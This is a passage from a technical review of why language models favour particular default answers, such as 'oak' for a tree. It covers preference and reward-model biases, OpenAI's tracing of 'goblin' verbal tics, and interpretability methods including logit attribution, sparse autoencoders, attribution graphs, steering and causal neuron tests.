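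For the matched pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in the difference in average log-probability was associated with 42% to 47% higher odds of a higher helpfulness rating. But equally correct responses can still differ in usefulness. The more predictable one may also be clearer or more complete, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. A stricter test would ask people to compare answers that differ only in which valid example they give.

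We also can't infer from the estimates how strong the effect is for one-word answers. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression uses the average per token. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.57, the exponent for a one-token answer would be 6.7, which would raise oak from 50% to about 97%. For answers of 200 tokens each, the same reward would give an exponent of only about 1.03. HelpSteer's raters judged ordinary chat responses, so applying their $\alpha$ to a request to name a tree is an extrapolation.

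Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other preference datasets. In samples of 2,500 pairs from each, the preferred response had the higher likelihood in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These pairs weren't matched on correctness, so part of the effect may reflect quality. GPT-4 made the comparisons in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result concerns a model's preferences rather than people's.

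Developers often use models as judges, so the judges' biases matter too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that favour responses from models in their own family. On average, the judges gave each token in those responses about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' responses. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%, but the paper doesn't settle whether predictability causes the preference.

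*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing as a judge. This weakens the case for a feedback loop in which post-training increases that preference, so that each generation of judges might reward a narrower range of answers than the last.

Reward models favour common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to individual words with how often those words occur in English. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models for a query about the "best" thing, and in seven of ten for a query about the "worst". The effect remained after adjusting for how positive the words are. This preference could make a common word the default, but it would favour potato, the more common word, over carrot.

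In Parikh's checkpoints, the largest shift towards the common answers happens during SFT, when none of these rewards act. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no general tendency to concentrate answers, and that a fine-tuned model's answers can be less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. For a default that appears at SFT, the training examples are therefore a more promising place to look than the reward. A later section covers Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, which asks the model for several answers with probabilities and leaves the reward unchanged.

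### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces a verbal habit to a reward more completely than any other public account. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors when nothing in the conversation called for them. Writing a metaphor differs from naming a tree on request, but in both cases the model chooses freely among many suitable options.

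In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these increases don't show how common the words were. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but a change in what users asked about could also have contributed.

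The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses. This doesn't show that the personality caused the mentions, because people who chose it may have been more likely to discuss fantasy or games.

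OpenAI then examined the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing responses to the same task removes the influence of the topic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because a response that mentions goblins may also be more playful in other ways. To test the word, an investigator could replace it with another noun in otherwise identical responses and score them again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Even so, if responses with goblins score higher for any reason, reinforcement learning will tend to make goblins more common, so the comparison is stronger evidence than the usage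 figures.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the creatures also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though the levels could still differ. If mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt, for example, they might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. The parallel rise supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because another reward or a change in the data could have increased mentions in both conditions.

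Reusing the model's responses as training data could have spread the habit further. Responses that scored well during reinforcement learning can become examples for SFT, which makes the next model more likely to produce the same words. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As with "serendipity", finding the words in the data shows one way the model could have picked up the habit, but not how much the data contributed.

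OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. This intervention on the live product is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt caused many of the mentions users saw. It doesn't show how the model acquired the habit, because removing a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase, so the habit must have come from the new model's weights or another part of its set-up. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a stopgap instruction to Codex telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026).

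For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes at once, OpenAI can't tell from a fall in goblin mentions which change caused it. To separate the effects, it could train four copies of a model from the same checkpoint: one with both the reward and the filter, one with only the reward, one with only the filter, and one with neither. If the reward made goblins more common outside the Nerdy personality even with filtered data, the reward alone would be enough to spread them.

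## Finding the neurons and features that favour an answer

Finding the training examples or reward behind a default doesn't explain how the trained model produces it. Researchers with access to the weights can look for the neurons, attention heads or features that make the model favour "oak" over other answers. Even a small model has tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers usually start by giving each one a score that takes little compute, then use the scores to choose which neurons to test in experiments.

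### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest score relies on the residual stream being a sum, to which a neuron with activation $z$ adds $z\mathbf{v}$. If $\mathbf{u}_a$ and $\mathbf{u}_b$ are the stored vectors that the network uses to compute the logits of answers $a$ and $b$, the neuron's direct contribution to the lead of $a$ over $b$, in logits, is

$$D = z\,\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_a-\mathbf{u}_b)$$

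In a hypothetical network whose residual stream has only two dimensions, the stored vector is (0.7, 0.5) for oak and (0.1, 0.5) for maple. Subtracting the maple vector from the oak vector gives (0.6, 0).

| Neuron | $z$ | $\mathbf{v}$ | Added to oak's logit | Added to maple's logit | Change in oak's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| B | 3 | (0, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
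| C | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Neuron A multiplies the odds of oak against maple by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. Neuron B adds far more to oak's logit, but it adds just as much to maple's, as a neuron that promotes trees in general might. Ranking neurons by their effect on oak alone would put B first, even though B doesn't change the odds between the two trees. B could also rank first if oak were compared with "hammer", so the best comparison is with another valid answer that the model often gives, such as broccoli when the answer is carrot.

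When two answers begin with the same token, the investigator has to compute the score at the first token where they differ. For example, if a model writes one digit at a time, 17 and 15 both start with "1", so every neuron scores zero at the first digit and the investigator has to use the second.

The formula also leaves out the rescaling of the residual stream just before the network computes the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that act through this step. Their output vectors, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, lie almost entirely in about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which have almost no effect on any logit. Direct attribution therefore gives these neurons a score near zero. But their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the rescaling step divides it by a larger number and all the logits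 shrink. When the researchers held the scale fixed, the effect of six such neurons on the model's prediction error fell substantially, while that of 100 random neurons hardly changed.

Stolfo and colleagues call them entropy neurons. Shrinking every logit has the same effect as raising the temperature, so an entropy neuron can't make maple more likely than oak. It could help determine whether oak's probability is 84% or 63%, the values at temperatures 1 and 2 in the first section's example.

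### Gradient attribution

A neuron in an early or middle layer may favour oak mainly by changing what later layers do. Gradient attribution includes these indirect effects. Let $m$ be the logit of oak minus the logit of maple. The gradient $\partial m/\partial z$ is the rate at which this lead changes as the neuron's activation changes, so replacing the activation $z$ with another value $z'$ should change the lead by about

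$$\Delta m \approx (z'-z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

Setting $z'$ to zero gives the estimated effect of removing the neuron. If $z$ is 3 and the gradient is 0.4, removal should reduce oak's lead by about 1.2 logits. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. If a neuron acts only through the direct route and the scale is held fixed, the gradient equals $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_a-\mathbf{u}_b)$ and the two methods give the same result.

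The two methods can produce very different shortlists. The neuron that Huang and Liu chose to study for number choice in Qwen3-4B ranked first by gradient but 31st by direct score. Indirect effects may explain the gap, but it may also arise because their direct score covered only the first digit of the answer, while their gradient score covered the whole number.

The gradient estimate also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often false for large changes. Investigators can combine the estimate with real measurements. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for questions that take two steps to answer. Yavuz ranked the neurons by the estimate, measured the real effects of the top 300, and chose twelve per question for closer study. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six were the next highest by the estimate,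 so that neurons with weak individual effects could also be included.

Showing that neurons affect an answer does not show that they encode it. In another experiment, Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the correct option's lead by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But the same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, and replacing the activations of all twelve with their values from other capital questions barely changed the answers' leads. The model depended on these neurons, but the experiment found no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

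The same could happen with oak. A neuron might score highly on "Name a tree" and just as highly on "Name a tool" because the model relies on it for any one-word answer. Setting $z'$ to the neuron's activation on another prompt, instead of to zero, would give such a neuron a low score.

A shortlist may also be one of several that would work. In Yavuz's two-step questions, a model might have to name the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. Replacing the activations of twelve neurons with those from a question about the hero often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across three small models, replacing all twelve put the other answer ahead in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets of the twelve with no neuron in common could each do this alone. Such pairs were more common when the original answer had a narrow lead, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "narrow" after seeing some of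 the data. Finding neurons that favour oak therefore doesn't rule out others that would have been enough without them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because a typical neuron performs several unrelated functions, many researchers score features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations $\mathbf{x}$ from one layer of the model. It first converts them into feature activations $\mathbf{f}$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

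$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{x}W_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{f}\,W_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vectors $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are learned. There are many more features than dimensions in $\mathbf{x}$, often tens of thousands, but the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero on any given input. A common training loss is

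$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the $k$ most active features.

Row $\mathbf{w}_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the rebuilt activations. For an SAE trained on the residual stream, feature $i$ therefore directly contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{u}_a-\mathbf{u}_b)$ to oak's lead, the same formula as for a neuron. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so part of the preference for oak may lie in the remainder $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which no feature describes.

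Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a feature's column in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it becomes active, while its row in $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds. So a feature that becomes active whenever "oak" appears in a text may do nothing to make the model write "oak".

Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's row by the stored vectors to see which tokens it promotes. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These shares depend on thresholds that they set at the median of one reference layer. Their criteria also require the ten most promoted tokens to be spelled alike, as "http" and "HTTPS" are, so a feature that promoted oak, maple and larch would probably fail.

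For features that passed, the calculation predicted real effects. Liu and Deng removed 100 of these features per layer, each on the text where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of the token it promoted most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparable feature without a coherent group. This supports using direct attribution to find candidate "say oak" features, at least among those close to the output.

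### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features, using a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, and kept the original model's attention patterns fixed. They then computed how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

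When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". A similar graph for oak might run from "tree" and "name an example" through "say a tree" to "say oak". Much of that graph would support every tree, so to learn why the model picks oak over maple, an investigator would need to trace back from the difference between their logits.

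The researchers did find the basis of a kind of default when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used features that all three languages share, but the features for "say large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words than to those of other languages. The researchers describe English as the default output. This case differs from choosing an example because the prompt's language normally determines the right answer, whereas nothing in "Name a tree" determines which tree to name.

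The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graphs also can't show why a head attends where it does. In the French version of the antonym prompt, an important step seems to work by changing attention, so the method missed it.

### Neurons that track word frequency

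The census results show that models don't simply give the most common word, but a model could still contain parts that push its output towards common words. In the same 2024 paper, Stolfo and colleagues found such parts in the last MLP layer of Pythia 410M, a small base model with public training data. They first expressed frequency as a direction in the space of logits. If $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the training text and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, its entry is

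$$d_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log p_j$$

Adding $c\,d_i$ to every logit makes common tokens more probable when $c$ is positive and less probable when it is negative. It multiplies the odds of token 1 against token 2 by $(p_1/p_2)^c$. If "potato" is three times as common as "carrot" and each is a single token, a $c$ of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "potato" against "carrot" by about 1.7.

Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared, so these neurons worked largely by moving the output towards or away from overall token frequency. The researchers call them token frequency neurons and also found some in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

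When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M is more active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The researchers infer that the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron partly corrects this.

Such a neuron can't single out carrot. With a positive $c$ it favours potato over carrot, and with a negative $c$ it favours carrot over potato but favours rarer words such as "kohlrabi" even more. It could still contribute to the default alongside neurons that raise a few familiar vegetables. Nobody has measured this contribution for a category request, and Stolfo and colleagues studied small base models running on ordinary text.

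Later work has focused on rare tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that predicting a rare token involves an extra group of highly influential neurons that common tokens don't use. These neurons are scattered across the layer, and the model doesn't seem to route attention to them specially. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) finds that these scattered neurons tend to be active together. An unusual word such as "serendipity" therefore probably comes from many small contributions rather than one separate module.

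Token frequency can also affect operations unrelated to frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies how token frequency changes the groups of components that researchers identify for a task, cites earlier evidence that models copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones. A low score for a rare tree name could reflect the model's general weakness in handling that word as well as a preference for oak.

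### Co-occurrence and internal representations

Training frequency also affects how a model represents the relation between two words. As an earlier section reported, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* found a strong correlation between how often two names occur together and how well a simple linear function reproduces the relation between them. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the model's internal vector for a subject such as France, the function is

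$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ is the vector from which the model produces the answer. The researchers fitted one matrix $W$ and one vector $\mathbf{b}$ per relation, using eight examples. They then used the function to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the model switched to another subject's answer, for instance from trumpet to guitar when asked what Miles Davis plays.

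These edits worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how early in pretraining the model reached its threshold. Below the threshold, a model could still know the facts. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked for only 44%.

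The study covers facts with one right answer and leaves other relations to future work. An investigator could extend it by fitting a function that maps categories to their default examples, such as "tool" to "hammer" and "desert" to "Sahara". They could then apply the function to "tree". If the result was "oak", the model would have a general way of representing a category's leading example. That would help locate the default, but it wouldn't explain why oak is the default.

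### Promoting several answers at once

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) comes closer to free choice, because its questions have many right answers. Yan and Jia asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist, or three films with an actor. At each of the three answer steps, they applied the logit calculation to the output of every attention and MLP layer and tracked the scores of the subject (the country, artist or actor) and of the three answers.

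In the middle layers, attention copies information about the country to the position where the next answer will begin. MLPs from the middle layers onwards then raise the logits of all three answers, including any that the model has already written. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits, and the MLPs strengthen this effect. For China, Mistral promotes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, and suppresses Beijing only after writing it.

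Yan and Jia tested which words mattered by adding noise to the representations of the country or the earlier answers and then restoring individual activations. Restoring the most important activations raised the probability of the expected answer by about 55 percentage points, which is causal evidence that the model uses both the country and the earlier answers. The layer-by-layer account of promotion and suppression depends more on the logit calculation, which Yan and Jia warn is less reliable in early layers.

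The mechanism suggests why a default can be so persistent. In Parikh's census, each request started a new conversation, so the model never had an earlier "oak" to suppress. The mechanism also fits the narrow range of second choices. If the model promotes carrot and broccoli together, broccoli is likely to replace carrot when something suppresses carrot.

The experiment doesn't explain why Beijing comes first. Yan and Jia tracked only the three answers the model went on to give, so the results can't show whether the model also promoted Shenzhen or dozens of other cities. They also kept only cases where all three answers were correct, about 70% of those for cities but only 10% to 15% of those for songs and films. The mechanism may differ when a model knows its subject less well.

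### Rhymes chosen before the line

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit", both valid endings, were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed to fit. In one test, they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn. This affected the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

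These experiments show that the model can hold several candidates before it answers and that features for one of them can determine which one it chooses. But "rabbit" wasn't an unprompted default, because the first line mentions a carrot. And the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the features or because the model doesn't always plan. "Name a tree" also calls for an immediate answer, so the model may choose between oak and maple in a single pass through the network.

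### Golden Gate Claude

For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic offered the public a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into almost any conversation. When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stresses in *Golden Gate Claude* that it had neither added a system prompt nor fine-tuned the model.

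Amplifying the bridge feature gave the model a new default, but this does little to explain why the ordinary model prefers one pelican name to another, since the feature may be inactive when someone asks for a name. Many other features could also impose a default if amplified enough. A feature helps explain a natural default only if it is active when the model chooses and removing its normal activity shrinks the answer's lead over the alternatives.

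The strength of an edit therefore matters. Lindsey and colleagues had to add the synonym features at about six times their natural activation to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym. The result shows that the features can change the answer at that strength, but they may rarely, if ever, be that active without an edit.

### Stated favourites

The feature-level study that comes closest to default examples is about what models say they find interesting. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, gave three small models 20 prompts such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. They collected 100 replies per prompt from each of Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, and 50 per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B.

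The models favoured different words. At least one of eight words, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning", appeared in 81.7% of Qwen's replies to the personal prompts but in 0.3% of its practical replies. Gemma tended to compare itself with humans, while Llama wrote about science and the abilities of AI.

The researchers ranked SAE features by how much more active they were in replies with the characteristic words than in replies without them. They then steered the top feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream at every token. A negative multiple reduced the characteristic words to between 9% and 40% of their original rate, depending on the model. In Llama, a positive multiple produced such words in 50% to 80% of practical replies, most of which remained fluent.

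The features therefore influence which words the models use when they talk about their interests. The study does not explain why a model favours one question over another, because it scores writing style, and words such as "experience" and "understanding" can occur in replies about many subjects. Two of the three SAEs were also trained on base models, although the researchers applied them to tuned ones.

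### The reliability of feature labels

Each feature on a shortlist usually comes with a short label, which makes the list easy to misread. A language model or a person writes the label by looking at the texts where the feature is most active and summarising what they have in common. A feature labelled "oak trees" has therefore been active in texts about oaks, but it may not make the model choose oak.

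*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguished literary prose from AI-generated text. Removing them often improved the model's writing. Some may have responded to literary language by making the model less likely to produce it.

A feature's label can also fail to describe its effect when the steering strength changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature labelled as a disclaimer about being an AI. If the label were accurate, strengthening the feature should have kept the disclaimers or added more.

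| Steering coefficient | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought. Only 12 of the 96 replies at that setting were free of repetitive wording, compared with 89 without steering, so damage to the text explains part of the change. But in Gemma, steering against a similar feature raised the share of replies written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and nearly nine in ten replies were free of such repetition.

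A coefficient of 500 is a large change, about a third of the average length of Qwen's residual stream on the test prompts, so the label might still describe what the feature does at its ordinary strength. Small changes around the ordinary activation are a more relevant test for studying a natural default. Still, the experiment shows that one successful run at one strength is not enough to confirm a label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 of Qwen's features and found no other coherent switch of this kind, so it may be uncommon.

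Some of the disappointment with SAEs may come from how their features are labelled rather than from the features themselves. A 2025 benchmark found that simpler methods steered models better than SAE features did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different way of choosing labels, and the features performed about as well as LoRA fine-tuning, one of the benchmark's baselines. Steering a model towards a named concept is still a different task from finding the feature behind a choice the model already makes.

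### How far this explains "oak"

No published study seems to have traced the neurons or features behind an answer to "Name a tree" or a similar request. Existing work shows that models can promote several valid answers together, adjust their output for word frequency, and represent candidate words before using them, but it doesn't identify what makes a model favour oak over maple.

In the census, models named diamond far more often when asked for "a precious stone" than for "a gemstone". If an open model shows the same shift, an investigator could score each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two wordings by the gradient of diamond's lead over sapphire. Neurons that promote gemstones in general should mostly score low, because they would be active under both wordings and raise both stones. Neurons that respond to the change of wording and favour diamond would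 score highest, and these would be the first to test.

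## Testing whether a neuron causes the choice

Attribution scores only identify candidate neurons. To test whether a neuron affects the choice between two valid answers, an investigator has to change its activation while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. In November 2026, Huang and Liu did this for numbers, tracing the effect of a small edit to a single neuron through to the digits the model wrote.

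### What a causal test needs

Removing a suspected cause and adding it can give different results. Suppose two neurons each raise oak's score enough to put it first. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a removal test would miss both, although adding either to a run without them would produce "oak". If oak needs both neurons, removing either changes the answer, but adding only one does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this contrast to explain why removal tests whether a component is necessary and addition tests whether it is sufficient. A removal test can also make an important component look minor, because other components may compensate for the missing one. The paper cites a study in which this compensation made up about 70% of the loss.

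The size of the change also matters. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names something the model doesn't know. Steering the feature at a previously published strength raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting it to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. Che and Li therefore recommend copying natural values between matched prompts. Copying this feature's value from prompts about unknown things to prompts about known ones transferred 12% of the difference in how often the model declined. The same test transferred 95% of the difference for a set of 147 grammatical features in a small model, so it can detect a strong effect.

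Investigators also need a control, and random neurons are often too weak a control. Yavuz found with capital cities that neurons can outperform random neurons without any sign that they carry information about the particular answer. For directions fitted to data, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) offers a stricter control, which is to repeat the fitting with scrambled labels. The paper reports that in the model with the largest apparent effect, the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of that effect.

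When several answers are valid, the other answers can serve as a control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses Sudoku boards on which two moves are correct. Fixing the neurons for one move at their average activation lowered that move's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, but changed the other move's logit by only 0.66. Those neurons made one correct move more likely relative to the other. A neuron that causes a model to choose "oak" as its example of a tree would have to do the same for "oak" relative to other trees.

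The final test should use new prompts, because an investigator picks a neuron for its effect on certain prompts and will find an effect there. The test should also record the probabilities and the completed answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject looks much more important when the measure is probability than when it is the difference between two logits. A logit difference is a steadier measure of influence, but it covers only two answers, and the model may give a third.

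Huang and Liu report such differences as log-odds, measured in nats (natural-log units). A change of 0.1 nat multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 1.1, and a change of 1 nat by about 2.7.

### How Huang and Liu selected the neuron

The researchers focused most closely on L29:8172, which is neuron 8172 in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers numbered 0 to 35. They took twelve wordings of a request for a number between 1 and 30 and changed the upper limit to 20, 35, 40 or 50. For each neuron, they recorded how much this changed its activation just before the model wrote the number. They then calculated two scores. One is the change multiplied by the neuron's direct effect on the first digit, and the other is the change multiplied by the gradient.

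The search covered only the last quarter of the layers, so it can't rule out a role for earlier ones. It took the top twenty neurons on each score and kept the best twenty overall. L29:8172 made this list on its gradient score alone.

They then set each candidate neuron's activation to zero. They rejected any neuron whose removal changed the model's most common answer for the ranges 1–10, 1–30 or 1–100. From the rest, they chose the one whose removal most increased the probability of 17 for the range 1–40. Exploratory tests had already pointed to L29:8172, so this procedure formally compared it with the alternatives but did not discover it independently.

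The same kind of search found a neuron in each of two related models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. In the two largest models tested, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, no single neuron met the criterion. The number choices of those two models may depend on many neurons with small effects, or on layers the search didn't cover.

### Removing the neuron at 1–40

For the main removal test, Huang and Liu wrote twenty new wordings of the 1–40 request. They kept the ones where the model naturally gave a plain number in a suitable place, and sampled 32 replies to each.

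| Model | Neuron | Wordings used | Replies of 17 before | Replies of 17 after removal | Largest rise in the probability of 17 from removing a random neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | L29:8172 | 16 | 2% | 77% | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | L29:8172 | 17 | 0% | 69% | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | L29:385 | 20 | 15% | 95% | 0.001 |

This is strong evidence that the neurons affect the choice at 1–40, and that the effect doesn't depend on the wordings used to find them. The range wasn't new, though, because the researchers had selected the neurons for their effect at 1–40. Removing L29:8172 makes 17 more common, so the neuron's normal activity makes 17 less common at this range. In two cases that Huang and Liu recorded in detail, removal changed the reply from 23 to 17.

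The last column overstates the contrast with other neurons. The researchers tested 100 random neurons per model, matching them to the selected one by the length of the output vector $\mathbf{v}$ but not by activation. A random neuron may be almost inactive on these prompts, so setting it to zero would remove almost nothing.

Removal also had side effects. In Qwen3-4B, it changed an answer for the range 1–20 from 13 to 5, although the researchers had required that answer to stay the same. None of the three models met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In a separate test on 571 arithmetic problems, removal changed the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.7 percentage points. For 3.4% of the problems the change was more than 5 points, and the largest was 62 points. L29:8172 therefore matters even when the model doesn't have a free choice.

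Most of the neuron's effect on the first digit seems to pass through later layers. In the two recorded cases, the neuron's own contribution made up about 7% of the shift from "2" towards "1", while changes in the MLPs of layers 32 to 35 made up about 87%. This fits the neuron's low direct score. However, the percentages come from adding up recorded contributions, not from intervening on each layer separately.

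### Predicting the direction of an edit

For a more precise test, Huang and Liu used a smaller edit. Its fixed dose was about 1.82, a quarter of the typical change in the neuron's activation when the upper limit rose from 30 to 35. They also chose a second neuron, L34:2836, with its own dose.

Before running the test, the researchers wrote down which way each edit should move the odds of 17 against 23 for the range 1–30. Raising L29:8172 should favour 17, raising L34:2836 should favour 23, and lowering either should do the opposite. Two neurons, two directions and eighteen prompts gave 72 predictions. They counted a shift of 0.05 nat or less as unresolved.

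The results matched 70 of the 72 predictions, and the other two were unresolved. For six prompts not used to choose the neurons, 22 of 24 predictions held. However, many of the eighteen prompts were nearly identical, some differing only by a full stop, so the 72 results are far from independent.

Getting the direction of a shift right was also easier than the score suggests. For each neuron, the researchers edited one control neuron by an amount that added a vector of the same length to the residual stream. The control for L29:8172 moved the odds in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 tests and clearly in the opposite direction in only two. The size of the shift distinguishes the neurons from their controls better than its direction does. L29:8172 shifted the log-odds by an average of 0.64 nat on the twelve older prompts, roughly ten times as much as its control, and by 0.53 nat on the six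 others, roughly eight times as much.

### An edit that changes 17 to 15

Of the 199 conditions that Huang and Liu measured in this experiment, only one changed the most probable answer. The prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Raising the activation of L29:8172 from −9.86 to −8.04 changed the model's reply from 17 to 15.

| Answer | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit | Relative change |
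|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59.6% | 49.2% | −17% |
| 15 | 40.4% | 50.7% | +26% |
| 23 | 0.000018% | 0.0000098% | −45% |

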